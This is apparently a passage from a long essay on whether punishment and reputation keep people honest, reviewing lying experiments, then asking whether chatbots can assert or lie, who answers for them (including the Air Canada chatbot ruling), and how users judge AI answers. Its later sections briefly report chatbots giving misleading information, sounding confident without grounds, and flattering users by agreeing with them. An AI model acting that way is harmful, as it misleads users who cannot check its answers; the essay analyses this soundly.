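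The Mentawai did, however, often ask someone to mediate, especially in disputes between clans. They preferred shamans and elders, and about three-quarters of the mediators who were not government officials were third parties. A mediator can help a victim get compensation without punishing the offender. The payments may also deter offences, because relatives who have to contribute to them have a reason to watch one another.

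Wiessner found something similar in 333 customary court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea. Third parties often played important roles, but mainly to restore relationships between the people involved.

A larger comparison seems to contradict the Mentawai result. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, examined thousands of passages about 60 societies. They estimate that third parties punished offenders in 94% of these societies and that victims did so in 67%. In nearly all the societies with third-party punishment, some of the punishers were community members or institutions acting for the community in general. People punished on behalf of relatives in 39% of those societies and on behalf of friends or allies in 9%.

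Much of the contradiction comes from what the researchers counted. In the larger comparison, punishment meant any action that left an offender worse off, including gossip and ridicule, and the punisher could be a court or a chief. Two confirmed passages were enough for a society to count as having third-party punishment. This shows that such punishment exists almost everywhere, but not how often offenders escape it. Singh and Garfield started with individual offences and asked what happened next. This is a better way to estimate a liar's risk of punishment, but they studied only one society. Ethnographers may also be more likely to write about a dramatic punishment than about an offence that everyone ignored.

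Both studies covered many kinds of offence, so their totals don't show how people treated liars in particular. Experiments can isolate lying, but in much more artificial conditions.

### Do bystanders punish liars?

Ohtsubo, Masuda and colleagues (2010), in *Dishonesty invites costly third-party punishment*, asked whether people would pay to punish a lie told to someone else. Participants watched two players in a trust game. The second player could first send the first a message promising to return a particular amount. The first player then chose whether to hand over money, which would increase the total, and the second decided how much to return.

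In one experiment, the second player promised half of the total and returned less. Participants paid more to punish this player than to punish one who divided the money unequally without making a promise. In another, the second player promised more than half but returned exactly half. Sixteen of 30 participants punished this player even though the division was fair, compared with one of 30 who saw a fair division without the false promise.

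Some psychologists suspected that experiments like these exaggerate how willing people are to punish. In 2013 Eric Pedersen and colleagues identified five common problems:

1. Participants can only punish or do nothing, so anyone who wants to do something has to punish.
2. They may punish to impress someone who they think is watching.
3. They have to say what they would do in every possible case, fair and unfair, which hints at what the researchers expect.
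4. They have to imagine how angry they would be, and people are bad at predicting their feelings.
5. They may envy an unfair player who ends up richer than they are.

When Pedersen and colleagues removed these problems, bystanders rarely punished unfairness. The experiment with the fair liar had already avoided the last three, because participants reacted to one actual outcome and everyone had the same amount of money. *Does dishonesty really invite third-party punishment?* (Konishi and Ohtsubo, 2015) removed the other two by letting participants reward the second player as well as punish him, and by assuring them that neither the first player nor the experimenter they had met would learn what they did.

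In their version, each of the two players began with 500 yen. The first player handed over his 500, which the experimenters tripled, so the second had 2,000 yen to divide. The second player had promised to return either 1,000 or 1,300 yen, and always returned 1,000. Each participant had 1,000 yen and could spend it to raise or lower the second player's earnings by two yen for every yen spent.

| Second player's promise | Punished him | Rewarded him | Did nothing |
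|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen (kept) | 2 | 7 | 24 |
| 1,300 yen (broken) | 9 | 2 | 22 |

Some participants punished the liar even under the stricter test, but the share who did so fell from 53% to 27%. The evidence is also fragile, because the difference between the two rows would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard if one of the nine punishers had done nothing. Konishi and Ohtsubo excluded 17 of their original 83 participants, mostly because those participants doubted that the other players were real.

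The punishment was also mild. Participants who saw the broken promise spent an average of 26 yen on punishment, after subtracting what others spent on rewards, and this cost the liar about 52 yen. He had kept 300 yen more than he promised, so it would take about six such bystanders to cancel his gain. Two-thirds of the participants did nothing, so a liar with only one witness would probably have gone unpunished.

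### Does the threat of punishment make people honest?

Even if few people punish liars, the possibility of punishment might discourage lying. Experiments that test this usually involve a sender who knows which option is best for a receiver but would earn more if the receiver chose a different one. The sender recommends an option, and the receiver decides whether to follow the advice.

Early results were discouraging. In 2007 and 2009, Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Marc Vorsatz let receivers wipe out a sender's earnings by giving up all of their own. This did not make senders more honest. In another experiment, the receiver paid less to punish the sender, who lost only about a quarter of his starting money. This punishment helped only if receivers knew from the start that the sender had a reason to mislead them.

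In *Punishing liars*, Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2018) let receivers punish senders severely at no cost to themselves. A receiver who followed false advice and later learned that it was false could cut the sender's payment to €2. The experiment took place at a Spanish university, and each pair played only once, so senders had no lasting reputation to protect. The researchers also varied the chance that the receiver would learn the truth, and senders knew the chance.

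Each sender chose what to recommend in three situations. In the first, a successful lie earned the sender €1 and cost the receiver €1. In the second, it earned him €1 and cost her €10, and in the third, both amounts were €10. The table shows the share of senders who gave honest advice. The figures for the lower chances of discovery come from the statistical model that Behnk and colleagues fitted to their results.

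| Chance of discovery | Gains €1, costs €1 | Gains €1, costs €10 | Gains €10, costs €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, no punishment possible | 31% | 38% | 14% |
| 100% | 87% | 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 88% | 78% | 66% |
| 25% | 57% | 40% | 23% |
| 10% | 77% | 67% | 27% |

Punishment made a large difference when discovery was certain. Discovery alone was much less effective, since every receiver in the top row learned the truth and most senders lied anyway. That row comes from an earlier experiment with the same game, so the comparison is slightly less reliable than if Behnk and colleagues had run all the versions together.

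Halving the chance of discovery hardly affected honesty, although it made lying much more profitable. In the third situation, a sender whose advice the receiver followed would earn €5 by being honest. If he lied and she had a 50% chance of finding out, he would earn (0.5 × 15) + (0.5 × 2) = €8.50 on average, even if she punished him whenever she found out. Two-thirds of senders were still honest. Behnk and colleagues think people may dread being punished for a lie as well as losing the money, or may overestimate small risks.

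They conclude that monitoring can fall a long way without much loss of honesty, but this is too optimistic when a lie is valuable. At a 10% chance of discovery, most senders were honest when they could gain only €1, but only 27% were honest when they could gain €10. Deterring the most tempting lies therefore still requires a good chance of discovery. Oddly, senders were less honest at a 25% chance of discovery than at a 10% chance, but there were only about 30 senders at each level, so this may be an accident of who took part.

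In *Masculinity and Lying* (2021), the threat of punishment had a milder effect, reducing false messages from 37.5% to 25%. It did not seem to reduce another kind of deception, in which senders told the truth because they expected receivers to do the opposite of what the message suggested. Punishing only false statements may therefore leave people free to mislead in other ways, as Mary did with her truthful answer about her former boyfriend.

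Who punishes, and why, also matters. In a 2013 experiment by Erte Xiao, a third person could halve a sender's earnings at no cost. Deception fell if receivers knew whether this person had punished the sender, but not if the punisher made money from punishing. One explanation is that people learn from punishment what the group disapproves of, but a punisher who profits may only seem greedy.

### What if someone is merely watching?

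People might avoid lying because they would be ashamed if others knew, even if nobody could punish them. *Dishonesty under scrutiny* (van de Ven and Villeval, 2015) tested this in Lyon by adding an observer to the game between a sender and a receiver. The sender could earn €15 by lying successfully, while the honest outcome paid €5. The observer saw the message and earned €1 more if the receiver believed a lie.

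| What the observer could do | Senders who lied |
|---|---|
| See the message but not know who sent it | 45% |
| See the message and know who sent it | 47% |
| Chat with the sender before he chose | 42% |
| Tell the receiver that the sender had lied | 58% |

Senders who had to stand up in the room before choosing, so that the observer knew who they were, lied just as often as anonymous ones. In the chats, hardly anybody brought up right and wrong, and many pairs discussed how to mislead the receiver. When observers could pay €1 to expose a lie, about half were willing to, but senders were no more honest as a result.

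The observer may have failed to make senders feel ashamed because she gained from the lie. To test this, van de Ven and Villeval ran a second experiment in which some observers lost €8 if the lie succeeded. The experiment also gave senders ten options instead of two, which made it harder to mislead receivers by telling the truth. Senders lied 84% of the time when the observer gained from the lie and 83% when she lost by it.

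These results are fairly weak evidence against the idea that exposure alone keeps people honest. The first experiment had only 31 to 36 senders in each version, enough to detect a difference of about 30 percentage points but not a small one. The participants were also students who played only once. A student who lies for €10 in a game may still worry about lying to a friend, or about being seen to lie by someone who knows him and will meet him again.

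People who expose liars can also suffer for it. In a 2013 study, Ernesto Reuben and Matthew Stephenson found that lying became unprofitable when players could report each other to a central authority. But when groups could choose their own members, they often avoided people who had reported others. Some groups ended up with no one willing to report a lie, so the threat of punishment no longer deterred lying.

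### Gossip, exclusion or confrontation?

Gossip is safer than confronting or fining someone, and it may also do less damage. *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) compared gossip with punishment among 265 people who played in groups online. In each of four rounds, players decided how many points to contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone. Some could send notes about group members to those members' future partners. Others could spend points to punish a group member, who lost three points for each point spent. A third set of players could do both, and the rest could do neither.

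Players contributed an average of 7.4 points per round when they could gossip and 6.4 when they could not, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. They contributed 7.2 when they could punish and 6.6 when they could not, which could easily be chance. The effects on earnings were clearer. The option to gossip raised total earnings from about 56 points to 64, while the option to punish lowered them from 65 to 55, because punishment takes points from both the punisher and the punished player.

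Some of the benefit of gossip lasted when everyone later played a trust game in which nobody could gossip or punish. Players who had earlier been able to gossip returned 40% of the points available to them, and the others returned 32%. But the design favoured gossip over punishment, because sending a note was free. Punishment also seemed to be starting to work in the last two rounds, so it might have done better in a longer game.

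Gossip becomes a stronger sanction when listeners can act on it. In 2014, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Michael Schultz let players in a similar game share information about one another and exclude people from their groups. Players used the information to exclude selfish members, and the rest could then contribute with less fear of being exploited. Those who had been excluded later contributed about as much as those who had not. This suggests that exclusion can improve people's behaviour if others let them back in, a chance that people sent to the exile village outside the gates of Tenganan did not have.

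Both experiments were about selfishness rather than lying. This matters because other players could see exactly what each person had contributed, whereas the victim of a lie may never discover it.

*Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 257 Dutch adults, who answered questions every evening for two weeks. Participants described behaviour they thought was wrong, and the instructions gave a friend's lie as one example. They had gossiped about the offender in 44% of cases, confronted him in 35% and avoided him in 35%, sometimes doing more than one of these. When they were present at the time, they confronted him almost as often as they gossiped.

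People were more likely to confront an offender if they were the victim, had more power than he did, or valued him highly. They were more likely to gossip if he was more powerful, they valued him less, or the offence was more serious. Molho and colleagues think people weigh the benefit of changing an offender's behaviour against the risk of retaliation.

If people treat lies like other wrongs, a liar's friends will tend to confront her, while people who have little power over her, or aren't close to her, will tend to warn others. A powerful liar may therefore have a bad reputation but rarely hear a complaint. Gossip and avoidance can still protect other people from her lies, but she can't learn from these sanctions if she doesn't notice them.

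### Can punishment explain why speech is cheap?

Before Scott-Phillips argued that deterrents keep speech reliable, Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom made a similar case in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001). They argued that speech can be reliable without any sacrifice by honest speakers, as long as liars are penalized, even when speaker and listener have conflicting interests.

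If speakers know that lying would, on average, do them more harm than good, they won't lie, and nobody has to punish them. Speech still takes little effort because people rarely have to carry out the threat of punishment.

This makes the evidence on punishment harder to interpret. A community could go for months without punishing a liar either because the threat of punishment works or because nobody cares about lying. To tell which, a researcher would have to see what happens when someone lies, or compare how honest people are with and without the threat, as Behnk and colleagues tried to do. Konishi and Ohtsubo suggest that people may be readier to punish lies than unfairness, because speech that takes little effort depends on the punishment of dishonesty. Their result fits this idea, but nine punishers are weak support for it.

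Someone also has to impose the penalty. Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew argue in *Third-party monitoring and sanctions aid the evolution of language* (2015) that honest language evolves more easily if people other than the victim punish liars. Suppose the earlier lie, which gains 10 and has a one in five chance of discovery, puts at risk future exchanges worth 1 each to the liar. If only the victim would refuse to deal with her again, the liar would be deterred only if she expected more than 50 further exchanges with him, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. If ten people would refuse, just over five exchanges with each would be enough. Third parties can therefore deter lying even when relationships are fairly short.

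This doesn't explain why third parties would bother to punish liars. Paying to fine a stranger is a sacrifice, and Konishi and Ohtsubo accept that there is little evidence of third-party punishment in everyday life. But people who refuse to deal with a known liar also protect themselves, so they have a selfish reason to refuse unless the liar can offer something they can't get from anyone else.

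## Does an AI system have any standing to lose?

People can also refuse to deal with a chatbot that has misled them, but it is harder to say who loses when they do. A neighbour who lies has one name and one set of acquaintances, so it is clear whose standing is at risk. A chatbot's false answer has at least five possible speakers, and an angry user can take little away from most of them.

### Who is speaking?

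A language model is a very large set of numbers, which a company produces by training and can copy onto thousands of computers. The company replaces it with a new version from time to time. Other firms pay to use the model, add their own instructions and sell the result under their own name. Each of their customers has a separate conversation with it.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which stays the same for the shopper even if no single machine holds it. Similarly, different computers may handle successive messages in a conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects Chalmers's view. *One reason why we might be especially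 uncertain about AI* quotes his remark that ten underlying systems might produce one user's "friend" while the same ten produce millions of characters for other people.

If Chalmers is right, the speaker lasts only as long as the conversation. A user who catches it in a falsehood can stop talking to it, but he has no one to warn, because it won't talk to anyone else.

Attaching the reputation to the product has a different problem, because instructions can change a model's character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives examples from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Instructed to be a researcher, the model described itself as a professional researcher. In another role, it answered a direct question by saying it was a language model but also an engineer. When the experimenters also altered its internal activity to move it away from its usual assistant character, it denied being a language model. What users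 learn about one product may therefore tell them little about another that runs on the same model.

| Possible speaker | What could carry a reputation | What people could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Test results and users' experience across many products | Its use, though nothing suggests that it would mind |
| One version of the model | The same, until a new version replaces it | The same |
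| The product with its instructions | Its name and its reviews | Customers, whose loss hurts the company |
| The single conversation | One user's memory or saved copy | The rest of the conversation |
| The company | Its name, across all its products | Customers, money and permission to operate |

Only the company clearly has something to lose. But a bad report about a model can be more useful than one about a person, because the same model answers everybody. A friend who lies to her boss may never lie to you. But if a model gives one user a false answer, it may well repeat that answer to the next person who asks the same question under the same instructions.

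### The argument that chatbots cannot assert

Even if everyone agreed on who the speaker was, it might not be the kind of thing that can lose standing. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, conclude from this that current language models cannot assert anything, that is, state it as true. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, report the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

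1. Assertion is a social practice with norms. Philosophers disagree about whether the main norm is to state only what you know, what you believe, what you have good reason to believe or what is true.
2. Something can take part in this practice only if those it speaks with can sanction it for breaking the norms.
3. They can do so only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it.
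4. Users can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and training on human ratings may make some chatbots sensitive to this. But there is little reason to think that chatbots have interests, so losing credibility is not bad for them.
5. Current chatbots therefore cannot assert.

If this is right, they cannot lie either, since a liar has to state something. Butlin and Viebahn also require that a system's outputs have the function of describing the world. A model trained only to predict the next word of a text does not meet this requirement, but one trained further to give correct answers may.

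Butlin and Viebahn's argument depends mostly on the claim about interests. To defend it, they imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to them, but it would be odd to say that they punish it or that it asserts anything. To have interests, they suggest, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings. The journal accepted their paper in April 2024, so they were judging older chatbots than today's. But progress since then does not refute them, because a more capable system doesn't necessarily care about anything.

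Schlangen (2025) argues in a keynote lecture that a commitment is not a commitment if breaking it cannot have consequences. If so, "I'm certain" would mean less from a chatbot than from a human adviser, who loses more trust for a confident mistake than for a tentative one.

### Can something assert with nothing to lose?

People assert things even when nobody can punish them. A stranger leaving town tonight still asserts something when she tells you the bridge is closed. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that losing credibility can hurt a being of her kind, even if she escapes it this time.

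When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she answers "Zoo!", she seems to be telling them something. But Williams and Bayne point out that toddlers are not sensitive to their reputation in the way adults are, and that losing credibility isn't really bad for them. They conclude that assertion comes in degrees, much as walking does while a child is learning it, and they call both toddlers and chatbots "proto-asserters". Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can defend an answer, explain it, mostly avoid contradicting it, and withdraw it when a user shows that it is wrong.

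Chatbots may also have something like beliefs. In a 2024 study, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Other researchers warn against reading too much into earlier results of this kind. Such results bear on whether a chatbot can lie, but a chatbot could represent a statement as false and still lose nothing by making it.

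Williams and Bayne give good reasons to doubt that chatbots are wholly incapable of assertion, but they do not show that users can deter a chatbot from saying false things. They accept that chatbots may not be open to sanctions in the full sense that people are.

Developers, unlike users, can correct, retrain or withdraw a model that gives false answers. Retraining would be a sanction only if it took away something the system cared about, and the system could foresee that loss and avoid false statements because of it. Otherwise it is a repair, like recalibrating a thermometer. A repair may reduce false answers more than punishment would, but someone needs a reason to make it.

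Chalmers attributes "quasi-desires" to the entities he describes, and someone might argue that these are enough to give a chatbot interests. But if the speaker is a single conversation, the one that made the false statement has usually ended before the model is retrained, so retraining can't harm its interests. The retrained model will produce different speakers.

### Testimony, instrument readings or speech by proxy?

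People get information from chatbots whether or not chatbots assert anything. In 2018, the philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller proposed that machines produce "quasi-testimony". As Williams and Bayne explain it, a machine's output is quasi-testimony when its designers have made it resemble testimony closely enough and it follows norms similar to those for human testimony. A loudspeaker announcement or the time printed on a photograph would count. Users can then expect the machine to meet a standard, rather than merely predict that it will. Freiman and Miller seem to regard quasi-testimony as a real kind of testimony that differs from the human kind. But the category is too broad to explain what is special about a chatbot, which can answer objections to what it has said.

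Another view treats chatbots more like scientific instruments. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that their outputs are literally meaningless and that people who talk to them are playing a game of make-believe, as children do when they treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. The game can still give people knowledge of the world. On this view, a user should ask how often the system is right, not whether it is honest. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. This is a fair objection about the nature of chatbots, but it matters less for deterrence, since neither seems to suffer when people stop trusting it.

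A third possibility is that someone else speaks through the chatbot. Philip Nickel proposed this in 2013 and compared it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father makes the request and is responsible for it. If so, the speaker would have money and relationships to lose, which is what deterrence needs.

Often, though, nobody fits the father's role. When a general-purpose chatbot answers a question about medieval history, no one at the company has seen the answer or told the chatbot to give it. In Green and Michel's clearer case, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind whatever it produces, but most conversations with chatbots are not like that.

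Butlin and Viebahn raise a second difficulty. When a proxy reads out someone else's script, the assertion belongs entirely to the person she speaks for, because she adds nothing of her own. A proxy with more freedom, such as a spokeswoman answering questions, makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and others can sanction her if she gets this wrong. A chatbot is more like the spokeswoman because it composes its answers, so the earlier doubts about whether a chatbot can make assertions apply again.

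*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments people make by speaking are always owed by one particular speaker to another. A chatbot that cannot owe anything leaves a gap in that relationship, and most researchers have tried to fill it by holding the chatbot's owner responsible. The owner can compensate a user, but cannot easily take the chatbot's place in the conversation and explain why it gave that answer.

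### Do people think a machine can lie?

Most users have never heard of these theories, and many may treat a chatbot as a liar anyway. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) tested this with 333 people in the United States. Each read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed. Ken tells a guest that the manager is not in the hotel. In some versions Ken was an experienced employee, and in others he was an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. In half of the stories the manager had just gone out, so Ken's statement was accidentally true, like that of Sartre's prisoner.

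| Ken's statement | Said the human lied | Said the robot lied |
|---|---|---|
| False | 92% | 92% |
| Accidentally true | 75% | 64% |

The gap in the second row could easily be chance, but it is based on only 143 participants, so Kneer might have missed a real difference of that size. In every version, about three-quarters or more of the participants thought Ken had intended to deceive the guest, though when the statement was accidentally true, they thought this more often of the human than of the robot. They blamed the robot as much as the human.

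The story makes it easy to call the robot a liar because participants read that Ken "thinks" the manager is in her office, so they did not have to decide whether a robot can believe anything. Nobody tells people what a real chatbot believes, if anything. Kneer also notes that people are much less willing to say that an AI system wanted to make a painting, even when they accept the result as art, so their judgements depend on the setting.

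Later work has looked at other kinds of deception. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which 498 people each read about one robot, which either lied, hid an ability or internal state, or seemed to have one it lacked. People rated hiding something as the most deceptive and approved of it least. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues studied how people perceive "banal" deception by ChatGPT. They use the term for false, inaccurate or misleading output, a much broader category than lying.

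A robot loses nothing when people blame it, and blaming it may protect the people responsible for it. Kneer worries that if people blame a machine that someone used to deceive, that person will get less blame than he deserves. He reports that his experiments with Michael Stuart found this pattern. A company that wants to avoid responsibility for a false answer therefore has a reason to describe its chatbot as an independent speaker.

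### Air Canada's chatbot

One airline came close to doing so. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned an answer from the chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt visited the site in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died, and the chatbot gave information about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the airline issuing their ticket. The answer also linked to the real policy, which did not allow applications after the journey.

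Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days and did not get the refund. An airline representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

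Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. Nobody has established whether it invented the policy or repeated something an employee had written. The answer would not change the ruling, but it matters for the views about who was speaking.

If Butlin and Viebahn are right and the chatbot was a language model, it asserted nothing. Holding the chatbot responsible for its own actions would have left Moffatt with nobody to claim from. Moffatt relied on the answer as something that ought to meet the standards of customer service, which fits Freiman and Miller's view. But their view doesn't settle who should pay when an answer falls short of those standards. If the chatbot was an instrument, the airline had supplied a faulty one.

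The proxy view fits this case better than most, because the chatbot was answering for Air Canada about the airline's own rules. But the actual policy was the opposite of what the chatbot described. Someone can be responsible for what a proxy says without having meant it. If the girl in Nickel's example had asked for ten bags of flour, her father would not have requested ten, but the shopkeeper would still have expected him to sort it out.

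The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to keep its information accurate, whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information, and whether this had caused a loss. It did not have to decide who had asserted what, whether the chatbot believed anything, or whether anyone had lied. But the ruling depended on the airline's duty to its own customer. If Moffatt had asked another company's general-purpose chatbot, Air Canada would have had no part in the answer, and the ruling does not settle whether the other company would have owed anything.

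### Who has to be able to lose?

People can discover a false answer, trace it and tell others about it even if the speaker cannot suffer. Moffatt learned the truth from airline employees, had a screenshot showing where the false information came from, and could have warned anyone. These steps require evidence and people willing to pass it on.

Only someone with something to lose can suffer a penalty for false answers and foresee it, but this doesn't have to be the model. It can be a company, if users can identify it, if it loses enough when the chatbot gives false answers, and if it can change what the chatbot produces. Where someone runs a model anonymously, users may be able to show that its answers are false without finding anyone to hold responsible.

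A person tempted to lie decides whether to tell a particular lie, while the company behind a chatbot mostly decides how much to spend on accuracy before it knows what anyone will ask. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers a year about refunds, and fixing it would cost $50,000. If one customer in ten wins $812, the false answers cost the company $81,200, and it is worth fixing the chatbot. If only one in twenty does, they cost $40,600, and a company that cares only about money will leave the chatbot as it is. All the numbers in this example are invented except the $812 payment.

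This is closer to the crude check that Mercier defended, and it has the drawback that Morin identified, since a company can also avoid the penalty by making its chatbot decline to answer. The company seldom sees an answer before the user does, so the threat of a loss can only make it more careful in general. Only a speaker that knew it had something to lose itself would hesitate over a particular sentence.

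## Does human vigilance work on what AI systems say?

If a chatbot has nothing to lose by giving a false answer, the risk of being caught won't keep it accurate, and users have to rely more on their own judgement. People learn to judge testimony mostly by dealing with other people, whose manner and motives give some clue to whether they are right. A chatbot can have the same manner for quite different reasons.

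### What are the usual cues worth?

Someone who explains a difficult subject in clear, well-ordered sentences has usually studied it, so fluency is some evidence of knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people explain a subject fluently 60% of the time when they know it and 20% of the time when they don't. A fluent explanation then triples the odds that the speaker knows the subject. If a language model is fluent 99% of the time in both cases, its fluency doesn't change the odds.

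Confidence is informative in people because a confident speaker loses more trust if she is wrong. Developers train chatbots partly on the ratings of people who compare possible answers, and a rater can mark down only the mistakes she notices. Suppose she adds 3 points for sounding certain and takes off 12 for an error she catches, as in the earlier example of the human speaker. If she catches fewer than a quarter of the errors, sounding certain raises the average score however likely the answer is to be wrong. Training on her ratings would then produce a chatbot that sounds certain even about things she cannot check. Developers can reduce this problem by scoring answers against known facts, but users can't tell from a chatbot's tone whether its developers did so.

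Apparent benevolence is a similarly weak signal when it comes from a chatbot. A person who listens patiently to your problem is giving up her time, which suggests that she cares. A chatbot's patience doesn't suggest this, because it is equally patient with everyone and gives up nothing by listening. Training can also reward agreement. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Sharma and others in which raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. So a chatbot's warm agreement gives a user little reason to become more confident in what he already thinks.

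The last cue is a lack of visible self-interest. The acquaintance who knows about Japanese prints is a better guide when she has none to sell, because she has no reason to mislead. A chatbot earns no commission and may have no interests at all, but it can still make mistakes, which are a more common worry with chatbots than lying. The company that runs it, or a campaign that has given it instructions, may also have a motive the user can't see.

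Some people may turn to AI because they distrust the human alternatives. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 Colombian students whom they would choose as a guide in 30 situations: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The students chose an adult 35% of the time and a chatbot 28% of the time. They preferred chatbots mainly for factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented. Students who started with less trust in priests, peers or adults chose chatbots more often.

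Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call this "deferred trust", but some of the pattern may come from the study's design. The students had to choose one of five guides, so those who ruled out adults and priests would choose the others more often, whatever they thought of AI. The students also received no advice, so their choices don't show how much of a chatbot's answer they would have believed.

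### Two arguments about vigilance

Maynard hypothesizes that conversational AI gets past epistemic vigilance without deceiving anyone. He argues that people look for reasons to doubt what they hear and tend to accept it if they find none. A chatbot's fluency, helpfulness and lack of personal ambition are real, but he calls them "honest non-signals" because they don't indicate what they would in a person.

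People have learned to discount an advertiser's boasts because anyone can make them and it is obvious who profits. Maynard thinks AI answers escape this suspicion because they look as if they took effort, have no visible seller and respond to the reader's own question. He also worries that users will ask a chatbot whether an argument is good or a source is reliable instead of judging for themselves. On this view, even an accurate chatbot could do harm if people stopped checking its answers and then stopped checking other sources too.

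Maynard presents all this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, and the evidence he cites fits several explanations. For example, in Gerlich's 2025 study of 666 people, those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, but Maynard accepts that people who think less critically may use AI more.

He also thinks vigilance may hold up better when someone has warned users, the decision is important, or users have noticed earlier errors, know the subject well or are comparing several sources. These conditions make the hypothesis easier to test, but also narrower than its title suggests. Since Maynard thinks people learn part of their vigilance, they could become warier of chatbots, as they did of advertising.

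Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, distinguishes source vigilance from content vigilance and thinks that, with AI, only content vigilance still has much evidence to use. A listener can ask who a human speaker is, what she stands to gain, how often she has been right and who told her. A plain chatbot answer provides almost none of this information. Kubsch suggests that readers instead imagine an expert behind the words, based on the answer's tone and their own idea of how experts sound. A reader who trusts this imagined expert has only judged the tone again. Someone with bad experiences of science may make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer because it sounds scientific.

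Content vigilance can still work because a false claim may clash with what the reader knows. In Kubsch's example, a student asks an AI system why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time, and might receive any of three answers:

- Some of the ball's energy turns into heat and sound as the ball deforms against the floor. This is correct.
- Each bounce uses up some energy. Anyone who knows that energy is conserved can see that this is wrong.
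- By the "work-energy theorem", gravity dissipates some of the ball's energy as it rises. This is also wrong, because gravity returns all of that energy on the way down.

The student may know enough physics to reject the third answer but still accept it because of its technical language. Kubsch therefore thinks that the reader needs both knowledge and the willingness to act on a doubt when the answer sounds authoritative. If he can't resolve the doubt himself, he should leave the question open or take it to someone who can. Asking the chatbot to check itself only produces another answer that somebody has to judge.

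Mercier has argued that people are generally hard to fool. Kubsch agrees when the speaker is human, because a person who sounds confident is risking her reputation. But chatbots can sound just as confident without that risk, so evidence that people judge one another well may not apply to how they judge chatbots.

Kubsch's case is also an argument. Its claim about sources is plausible for a single answer in plain chat, but a user may know which system he is using and which questions it tends to get wrong. The claim about content leaves a practical problem, because people often consult a chatbot when they know little about the subject. Kubsch answers that they don't need to know the answer itself, only some related knowledge to check the claim against. That helps the student with the ball, but it helps much less with a question about a rare disease.

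### Can readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested 301 people in the United States on questions that few of them could answer alone. In the first experiments, 122 people read a model's answer with its normal explanation and estimated the chance that it was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

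The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.75 means that if you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher confidence 75% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
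| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had information about their own reliability that their explanations mostly did not convey. This counts against the claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) that nothing inside a language model distinguishes a true continuation of a text from a false one. It also suggests that the disconnected cues Maynard describes come partly from wording, which developers can change.

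In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Readers trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure", as they should. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they didn't answer more questions correctly themselves, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you the right one.

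Most participants had little knowledge to check the answers against. In the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Kubsch's argument would predict this for readers who don't know the subject.

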